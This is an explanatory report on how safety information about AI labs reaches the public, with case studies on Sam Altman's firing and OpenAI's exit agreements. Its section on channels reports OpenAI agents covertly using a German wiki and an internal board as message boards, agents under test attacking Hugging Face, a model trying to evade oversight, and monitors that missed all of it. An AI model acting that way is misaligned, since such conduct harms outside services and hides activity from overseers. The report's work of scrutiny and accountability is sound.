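# How reliably safety information about AI labs reaches the public through leaks, posts, journalism and forums

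## What are the informal channels, and how can their reliability be judged?

The public learns about safety at AI labs in two ways. One is structured disclosure, which is reporting with a fixed trigger, content, deadline and recipient, either required by law or promised by the company. The other is informal channels, which are any routes by which information about a lab becomes public without a rule requiring it. Examples include a leaked contract, a resignation post, a newspaper story, or something a stranger finds with a search engine. Since 2022, much of what outsiders know about safety at the labs has come through informal channels, so their accuracy matters to anyone who bases policy on them.

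### The labs and what counts as safety information

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the American non-profit publishes twice a year, grades nine companies. Five are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Facebook's owner Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok), which is now called SpaceXAI. Three are Chinese, namely Alibaba Cloud (Qwen), which is part of the Alibaba retail group, DeepSeek, best known for its R1 model, and Z.ai (GLM). The ninth is Mistral, the leading European developer.

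Several kinds of information about AI labs bear on safety. Test results show what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Labs usually publish a selection of these results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Incidents are cases in which a model, or the people running it, caused harm or came close. Broken commitments matter because most safety promises have been voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Security failures include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Governance disputes are relevant only when they affect safety, for example when nobody outside a lab can tell who has the power to stop a release.

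### Why outsiders know so little

Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of this is never made public, and outsiders cannot recover it by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The companies also use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that labs disclose information about such systems that outsiders now lack, including which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

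*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which rewrote its indicators and added companies that year. But some developers clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing, energy use and emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The more important finding for safety is that companies tend to publish test results but often say too little about the method for outsiders to repeat the test.

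Trade secrecy accounts for some of the silence. Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to AI companies, lists code, model designs, training data and deployment strategies as secrets worth guarding, and recommends giving employees access only to what their role requires. The advice is sensible, but it means that an employee who later speaks out may have seen only a small part of the company.

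Contracts do more to stop people from speaking. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise a company, sometimes even truthfully. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign one or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that it would have silenced them indefinitely, even about publicly known facts. Whistleblower law may not help, because a company can neutralise it with a broad non-disclosure agreement unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable (LawAI, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*).

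Before 2025, AI labs were under very little pressure to disclose safety information. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recount the main attempts to change this. The Biden administration's executive order addressing advanced models did not survive the change of president. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant in part to make safety practices public, though he signed a narrower law on training data. The commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit that year were voluntary. In June 2024, current and former lab employees wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Several jurisdictions have since passed reporting laws.

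According to The Information, a technology news outlet, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues take this concern seriously for some material. They say details of a live vulnerability should go first to the people who can fix it, and sensitive commercial facts might go only to a government. But they also argue that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it has already compiled much of the information for its own use. The trade-secret argument seems strong for withholding a model's design but weak for withholding the date of an incident.

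### What each channel can and cannot show

If a leaked document is genuine, it is good evidence of what a company wrote but poor evidence of what the company does. A leaked exit contract, for example, can establish that a company included a penalty, but not that it would have imposed it. After the disputed terms of its exit contracts became public, OpenAI promised not to enforce them. Leakers also choose what to release, so a leaked document may describe a policy that a later, unreleased memo reversed.

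When insiders post under their own names, readers can check their jobs, dates of employment and possible grievances. These insiders may also lose a good deal by speaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Taking a risk that large is strong evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a sincere person can misunderstand a decision made by more senior staff, and confidentiality terms may limit even a well-placed insider to generalities.

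When a news story relies on anonymous sources, the reporter knows who they are, but readers have to judge the claims without knowing the sources' positions or motives. A good newsroom can compare several sources, see documents and put the claims to the company. The Future of Life Institute preferred companies' own documents as evidence for its grades, but it credited investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. In September 2026 Reuters first reported that OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had used DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. Reuters' unnamed sources said OpenAI had known for weeks, a claim that TechSpot clearly attributed to them. OpenAI denied a related claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Other outlets repeated the account within days, but articles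 that rely on the same sources don't independently confirm it.

Outside investigators made the discovery. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki. Anyone can inspect the edits, but tying them to a company is harder. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* explains why the attribution was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting OpenAI, which anyone can invent, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has many other customers. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the news agency had published. The two researchers could show what happened and roughly when, but they had no way to see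 who inside OpenAI knew.

Labs give some outside investigators access, on terms the lab sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests labs' models or investigates their incidents. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, none of which outsiders could have found online. But OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded its own investigation process, and could redact any non-public information. METR disclosed these limits and reported that, except where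 it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that there was so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Forum analysis works from text that is already public. People on forums where safety researchers gather read system cards, company policies and investigation reports line by line, compare versions and look for changes or inconsistencies. From METR's footnotes, for example, they can learn that the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The footnotes also disclose that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of the investigators' judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. The method's great strength is that anyone can check the quotations, but what a company has published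 may not match what it has done. If a safety test is missing from a system card, the lab may have skipped it or run it without reporting it, and close reading cannot settle which. Journalists use the method too. TNW compared OpenAI's published admission that its Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight with the wiki incident, which the company knew about and had not published. The comparison establishes that the two overlapped in time, but not why OpenAI published one and not the other.

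### Scoring a claim

Reliability is a property of claims more than of channels, and a single news story may contain half a dozen claims of very different quality. The unit to score is therefore the individual claim in the first account, the earliest public version of a story. Six entries are enough for each:

- the date of the event;
- the date the company knew, taken as the earliest date on which its staff recognised what had happened;
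- the date of publication;
- the kind of evidence, such as a document, a named witness, an unnamed witness, public text or an outsider's own data;
- the later verdict: confirmed, partly right, wrong, disputed or unresolved;
- who corrected the claim, if anyone did.

A claim is "disputed" if informed parties contradict each other and no available evidence decides between them. It is "unresolved" if nobody in a position to know has answered. A correction is a visible change that tells readers what was wrong, so a silent edit does not count. Completeness is the share of the facts a policymaker would need that an account contained when it appeared. It is judged separately from accuracy because an accurate account can leave out so much that it is nearly useless.

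The dates give two delays. Event lag is the time from an event until the public learns of it, and knowledge lag is the time from when the company learns of the event until the public does. In an invented example, a company called Larkfield AI runs an agent that copies files from a supplier's computers without permission, and a newspaper reports it. The table gives two versions of this story to show why the two lags need separating.

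| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent copies the files | 1 March | 1 March |
| Larkfield's staff recognise what happened | 22 March | 5 May |
| Newspaper publishes | 10 May | 10 May |
| Event lag | 70 days | 70 days |
| Knowledge lag | 49 days | 5 days |

The public waits ten weeks in both versions. In A, Larkfield knew about the theft for seven of those weeks and kept quiet. In B, its monitoring missed the theft for more than nine weeks, and it had only just found out when the story ran. A rule requiring companies to report within, say, 15 days of discovery would have helped a great deal in A but not in B, where the remedy is better monitoring.

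Suppose that, relying on two unnamed employees, the newspaper also wrote that the agent took customer records. In June the supplier publishes its logs, which show that the agent copied only program code. The claim of a break-in is then counted as confirmed and the claim about customer records as wrong. The story as a whole is counted as partly right, and the supplier is credited with the correction.

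The dates are rarely this clear in real cases, and the date the company knew is usually the hardest to establish, because the company holds the evidence for it. The activity on the German wiki dates to May 2026 and the story appeared on 4 September, an event lag of between three and a little over four months. Unnamed sources put the knowledge lag at "weeks". Such a delay can include time before the company noticed the problem, so the whole of it can't be assumed to be concealment. By OpenAI's own account, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), agents used a separate, internal message board throughout May and June, and staff did not notice it for weeks. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

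Many verdicts are weak because they depend on the company's confirmation. A lab is likely to confirm only what it can no longer deny, so some true claims will remain "unresolved" for years. Official-looking assessments have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

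The most serious limit is that only stories that surfaced can be scored. If ten serious incidents took place and the press reported two of them without error, its record would look flawless even though the public knew nothing about the other eight. Nobody outside the labs knows how many serious incidents there have really been. The stories that surface are probably also unrepresentative, because an incident is more likely to come out if it left traces on somebody else's website or upset an employee who could risk speaking. Recorded delays will also look shorter than the true ones, because a tally made in December 2026 can't include an incident from that autumn that takes two years to come out.

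## How long did it take to learn why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and announced it the same day, but the reasons took much longer to come out. Because the directors knew their reasons when they voted, the whole delay counts as knowledge lag. A director first gave a list of examples in public after six months, a newspaper laid out the evidence in detail after sixteen months, and the main witnesses testified in open court after almost two and a half years.

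The reasons for Altman's firing matter for safety because a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its strongest power was to remove the chief executive if he strayed from the mission of building AI that benefits everyone. If the directors couldn't trust what he told them about safety checks, that safeguard was weaker than outsiders believed.

### One sentence from the board

OpenAI (2023) explained the firing in one sentence of its announcement, saying that the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company did not say what he had been less than candid about. The Associated Press (2023) asked the company that day and got no immediate answer.

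The sentence has held up as a description of what the directors believed, but it gave almost no detail. A policymaker could not tell from it whether Altman had hidden a dangerous model, a business deal or a quarrel. Other parts of the announcement have held up less well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted for the firing, later testified that the process was "rushed", and he blamed the board's inexperience. The board also expected a "seamless transition" under Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom it made interim chief executive. She held the post for two days and, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter report from the time, championed the effort to bring Altman back. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and by 22 November the company had agreed to reinstate him.

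The board also left out that much of the evidence against Altman had come from Murati. Staff who rallied behind her to demand his return did not know this.

### Rival explanations

While the board stayed silent, other people gave reasons for the firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on 18 November that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. One news report linked the firing to a research advance called Q*.

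The most popular theory was that effective altruists had staged a coup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. Within days, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, published an opinion piece blaming the directors' effective altruism.

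Some later evidence fits this theory. Sutskever testified under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive and that the talks ended very quickly, but he didn't know which company had approached the other. He also recalled Toner telling executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

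But all of that happened after the vote, and the same testimony suggests that Toner didn't start the move against Altman. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year and was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He thought the director who asked him to put his case in writing was most likely Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had also disapproved of an article Toner published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, and at one point he supported removing her from the board, so he is unlikely to have joined a coup led by her. The directors did have ties to the movement, but those ties probably don't explain the firing.

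On 1 December 2023 The New Yorker reported, citing an unnamed source, that Altman had played directors off against each other by misrepresenting what their colleagues thought. A week later The Washington Post reported that senior leaders at OpenAI had complained to the board about him before the firing, in part for setting employees against one another. The opening line of Sutskever's memo to the board, in which he accused Altman of "pitting his execs against one another", did not become public until almost two years later. The anonymous sources therefore had the outline right within three weeks of the firing, but to a reader in December 2023 these stories looked no better sourced than the one about Q*.

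### The review without a report

Murati's role became public in March 2024, when the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac posted his paper's finding that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing (mikeisaac, 2024). Murati replied in a note to staff that she had never gone to the board and had only answered directors who came to her. This may be literally true, since Sutskever was a director and he testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. But colleagues who read the note would have badly underestimated her contribution.

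The next day OpenAI announced the result of an outside investigation that the departing directors had insisted on. The law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or finances. It also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

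OpenAI released that summary but no report. More than two years later, The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *OpenAI #16*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the article at length, including its passage on the oral briefings in which new directors learned of the findings. Altman told the magazine he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received one. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this an "absolute, outright lie". The blogger calls the WilmerHale investigation "mostly fake", which seems too strong on the available evidence. WilmerHale did interview Sutskever, and he testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the work, although he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

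The lack of a report matters most for the finding about safety. A firing can be "about trust" and still concern safety if the untrustworthy statements were about safety checks. Without the evidence behind the summary, outsiders couldn't tell whether WilmerHale had looked into such statements and dismissed them or had treated them as part of the loss of trust.

### Named accounts

On a podcast in late May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said he lied to other directors after her October 2023 article to get her off the board. She also said that two executives had backed up their complaints with screenshots.

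This was much more informative than the first account. Toner had taken part in the decision, and she made specific claims under her own name that Altman could answer. She also had an obvious interest in showing that the board had acted reasonably. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the conclusions of the review, though the public couldn't read the report. Altman said that he significantly disagreed with her recollection of events, but didn't go through her points.

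The news site Axios had already partly checked one of those points. In February 2024 it reported that Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI confirmed this and said that using his name had been the quickest way to set up the fund, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. The company transferred control to someone else that spring. It is harder for outsiders to test Toner's remaining charge, that Altman kept his ownership of the fund from the board while presenting himself as a director with no financial stake in the company.

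Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who was writing a biography of Altman, published the next major account of the firing in the Journal on 28 March 2025. It gave details behind Toner's general claim about safety processes. In late 2022, as the board considered three contentious additions to GPT-4, Altman said that the safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved all of them. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman told Murati the legal department saw no need for a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, to go through the safety board, and that the company's top lawyer denied having said this when Murati checked. The article also covered an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India and described how Sutskever had gathered material for the directors.

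### Sutskever's deposition

Hagey's story was an exhibit at Sutskever's deposition, where one of its main subjects was questioned about it under oath, a rare test for a news story. Sutskever said that he had never spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. OpenAI's lawyer then read him two sentences. He confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement. He denied the second, that he had expected employees to cheer, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. By his account, the story was right about what he did and wrong about what he expected. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but the pattern is plausible, since other people can report a person's actions more reliably than his expectations.

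The deposition also produced the first detailed sworn account of the memo. Sutskever sent the 52-page memo only to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and used a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a second memo, about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and said that various lawyers had copies of it.

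Cross-examination showed that some of the memo's sourcing was thin. The memo included a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. (Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has disputed The New Yorker's account of that departure, though the blogger thinks Graham misread it.) A section on GPT-4 Turbo included an accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, the lawyer in Hagey's story. The screenshots were Murati's, and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Asked why he hadn't talked to other people named in the memo,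 he said it had not occurred to him.

None of this shows that the allegations were false. Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view, only "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But readers could easily have taken the chief scientist's memo and the chief technology officer's complaints as two independent lines of evidence, when the memo added no separate evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.

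Sutskever had reasons to be careful about both helping and hurting OpenAI. He had founded a competing company, but he still held OpenAI shares, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### The New Yorker and the trial

In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages from the Musk case. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists partial depositions of Altman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Brockman among them. The New Yorker published its investigation on 6 April. It drew on documents and more than 100 interviews, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*, and its writers had read about 70 pages of Sutskever's memos. The deposition has only 52 pages of memos, and the Brockman memo may account for the difference.

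Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of conclusive evidence in the memos, but described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people, told conflicting stories about who would appear on a live stream and been deceptive about safety requirements. They conceded that any one of these might seem minor. According to people on a call with the board after the firing, Altman was pressed to admit a pattern of deception and replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the magazine he did not recall this. The blogger, who had written about the affair since 2023, found only a handful of new details or confirmations about the firing. Finding so little new in such a large investigation is a good sign for the earlier reporting,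 though he is a severe critic of Altman and not a neutral judge.

Altman has admitted to handling the conflict badly, but not to dishonesty. In an essay quoted in *OpenAI #10*, also by thezvi, he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He responded to the New Yorker article with a statement, much of which is reproduced in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He wrote that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board" and described himself as conflict-averse. That trait could explain some of his colleagues' complaints, since a manager who hates conflict may tell each person what they want to hear.

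The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April. Futurism reported that Murati said in video testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. This repeated the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, but first-hand and under penalty of perjury. She also complained of his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she had wanted him to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. By the time of the trial, Murati ran a rival company, which gives her a motive to harm Altman. Her admission that she opposed the firing makes her more believable, because it doesn't help the board's case.

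In her deposition, Toner gave a scathing explanation for Murati's reticence in 2023. She described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind would blow and said, "She didn't realize that she was the wind," according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

Toner told the jury that there had been "no one single cause". She said the board had acted on a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified on 12 May and rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports the testimony of all three.

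Even testimony in open court can reach the public slightly distorted. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. But in his deposition, he said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected screenshots after directors asked for them. Both accounts may accurately reflect what he said on different days, but they give different impressions of how deliberate the case against Altman was.

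OpenAI won the case on 18 May, but the verdict settled none of this and did not clear Altman of misleading his board. A nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* correctly noted that the jury never reached the merits, though it put the verdict on a Sunday instead of a Monday. The claims were in any case about a different question, whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a profit-seeking business.

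### The allegations one by one

| Allegation | First public | Evidence | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman was not candid with the board | November 2023, in the board's announcement | Bare assertion at first; later Toner, Sutskever and Murati under oath | Altman testified that he is honest and trustworthy | Disputed. That the directors believed it is confirmed |
| He said a safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | May 2024 in general terms (Toner); March 2025 in detail (Hagey) | A director's account, then a newspaper's | Altman disagreed with Toner's recollection in general | Disputed. The panel's records could settle it |
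| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip safety review | March 2025 (Hagey) | Murati's screenshots in Sutskever's memo; Murati's own sworn testimony in 2026 | Altman's general denial of dishonesty in court | Disputed, with strong first-hand evidence for it |
| The board was not told before ChatGPT's release | May 2024 (Toner) | Toner's account; sworn testimony from a second former director, Shivon Zilis | Altman disagreed with Toner's recollection in general | Probably true |
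| He owned the start-up fund and did not tell the board | February 2024 (ownership); May 2024 (not telling the board) | Axios report, then Toner's account | OpenAI: a temporary arrangement, with no financial interest for Altman | Ownership confirmed; the rest disputed |
| Sutskever gave directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying | March 2025 (Hagey) | Newspaper account, then Sutskever under oath | Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty | Memo confirmed; many of its claims second-hand |

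Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release. This supports Toner's account on a point where Toner had been the main named witness. But Zilis's testimony calls for caution because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and Musk was asking the court to remove Altman.

### What the lawsuit added, and what remains open

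The anonymous reporting was mostly right, and the lawsuit showed where the story came from. A reporter who protects a source can't tell readers that two apparently separate accounts go back to the same person, but in the lawsuit a lawyer who had the memo asked about it page by page. The lawsuit also attached names to claims, so readers could consider Murati's rival company or Sutskever's shares when judging them.

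The evidence became public largely by luck. A billionaire with a competing AI company, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, was willing to pay for years of litigation. His lawyers chose their questions to help his case, and a magistrate had to rule that the firing was relevant before anyone could ask about it. If the court had dismissed the suit before trial on the ground that eventually defeated it, Murati, Toner and Sutskever would never have testified to a jury. The litigation also produced no document that settled the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) observed two weeks into the trial that no smoking gun had appeared, and the judge said that the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

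The basic reason for the firing now looks well established. The directors fired Altman because they had concluded that they could not rely on what he said. They based this largely on what Sutskever and Murati told them and partly on their own experience. People still dispute whether the directors were right. A person can tell different people contradictory things out of deceit, a wish to please or carelessness, and the witnesses mostly inferred which of these applied to Altman.

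The role of safety is also unsettled. Lightcap, Shear and the summary of the WilmerHale review all said or implied that safety had not driven the decision. That may be true in the narrow sense that no dangerous model prompted the firing. But at least two of the alleged untruths were about whether OpenAI's products had passed, or needed, a safety review, and a policymaker who relied on those early assurances would have missed these allegations. WilmerHale had access to far more internal documents than any reporter, and its evidence could probably settle whether the statements about safety reviews were false. As of April 2026, OpenAI had not released a report.

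## How did OpenAI's secret exit agreements come to light?

The exit agreements that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company became public in May 2024 because one researcher refused to sign. They had stayed secret for years partly because they also barred former staff from revealing the terms. Within two weeks, OpenAI had dropped the ban on criticism and begun releasing former staff from it.

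### How the agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which give the holder a share of the company's profits and work much like stock. Employees normally earned, or "vested", a quarter of a grant after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. At most companies, employees keep vested equity for good. But OpenAI's units came through a holding company, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required anyone who left to sign a general release of claims within 60 days, or the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones.

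The general release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left OpenAI free to add other terms. A new recruit who read the clause would probably have expected only a promise not to sue over past events, which is what a general release usually is.

Departing staff who signed the release from OpenAI (2024) agreed never to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people disclosed them. If they broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and take back the equity. In return, they received only the right to keep the units they had already earned. The covering letter gave them 60 days to sign, but the release expired after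 seven.

Former employees could still give information to government agencies and take part in official investigations. The release also did not affect any labour rights that a contract cannot waive. The ban on criticism therefore mainly kept information from journalists, researchers and the public.

### One researcher refuses

By the spring of 2024, people who followed OpenAI had noticed how little its former safety staff said. In his post *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months. One of them, William Saunders, had announced his resignation on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and answered "no comment" when a reader asked why he had quit.

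Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the seven, had left by 18 April. He wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). In *simeon_c’s Shortform* on LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that funders reward Kokotajlo for the money he had probably lost by not signing an agreement when he left. When another user asked how much he had given up, Kokotajlo replied that the equity would probably have been about 85% of his family's net worth. He had given it up so that he could still criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he wanted to say. He added that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

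Other users tried to work out what he had lost. One thought he probably meant unvested equity, which people normally forfeit when they quit. Another guessed, with little confidence, that cashing out vested equity depended on signing. The second guess was right, but nobody in the discussion produced a document to confirm it.

According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a later forum post, Kokotajlo then shared details with Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox. simeon_c thought the forum discussion had probably given her early hints and might even have prompted her reporting, but had no confirmation from her.

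### Two reports in five days

Piper (2024) published the first account, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on 17 May. She had seen the agreement, and it supported her main claims about the lifelong ban on criticism, the secrecy and the threat to vested equity. She relied on Kokotajlo’s public statements for what he had given up.

OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. A spokesperson later told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company said they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper put that to the spokesperson, they replied, "This statement reflects reality."

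Altman responded the next day and confirmed the story's most surprising claim, that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month and invited worried former employees to contact him.

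On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and put the most important ones online. Executives had signed several of them. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed the covering letter that made vested units conditional on a release, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. All three signatures on the last page of the holding company's agreement, which contained the 60-day clause, were Altman's.

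The signatures are stronger evidence against Kwon than against Altman. The letter Kwon signed was short and stated the condition on equity in one plain sentence. The agreement Altman signed was a dense legal document with the clause on page 51, and chief executives sometimes sign documents they have not read. The clause also mentioned only a release of claims, not a ban on criticism. But taking back earned equity is so unusual that a lawyer would probably have raised it with him. Vox asked OpenAI whether Altman's signature contradicted his statement and got no answer. His signature is confirmed, but whether he knew about the threat is unresolved.

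In a message leaked to Vox, Kwon had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But Piper also showed exit papers from 29 April 2024 with similar language. If Kwon's timing was right, OpenAI kept using the terms after noticing the problem.

The leaked emails showed how OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a representative insisted on a signature within seven days. OpenAI told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". A third refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then sent him new papers, this time threatening that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that OpenAI organises so that staff can turn their units into cash.

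That threat made Altman's assurance weaker than it seemed. The holding company's agreement let management decide who could sell, so OpenAI could stop a former employee from selling vested equity and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's. When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This answer did not address what would happen to someone who had refused to sign.

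Piper's second report relied less on testimony. She used unnamed sources to describe the "firestorm" inside OpenAI after her first story, and former employees told her they feared the company could still retaliate in other ways. Nobody established who had authorised the threat about tender offers.

### Was the release real?

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. The letters it then sent to former staff had different wording. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. In a letter to someone who had worked there in 2017, it lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret.

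A statement of intent is weaker than a release because a company can change its mind. Under the 2024 terms, both parties also had to sign any amendment. Beth Barnes, who leads research at the external evaluator METR, had received an informal email from OpenAI and wrote on LessWrong that the email's legal status was unclear.

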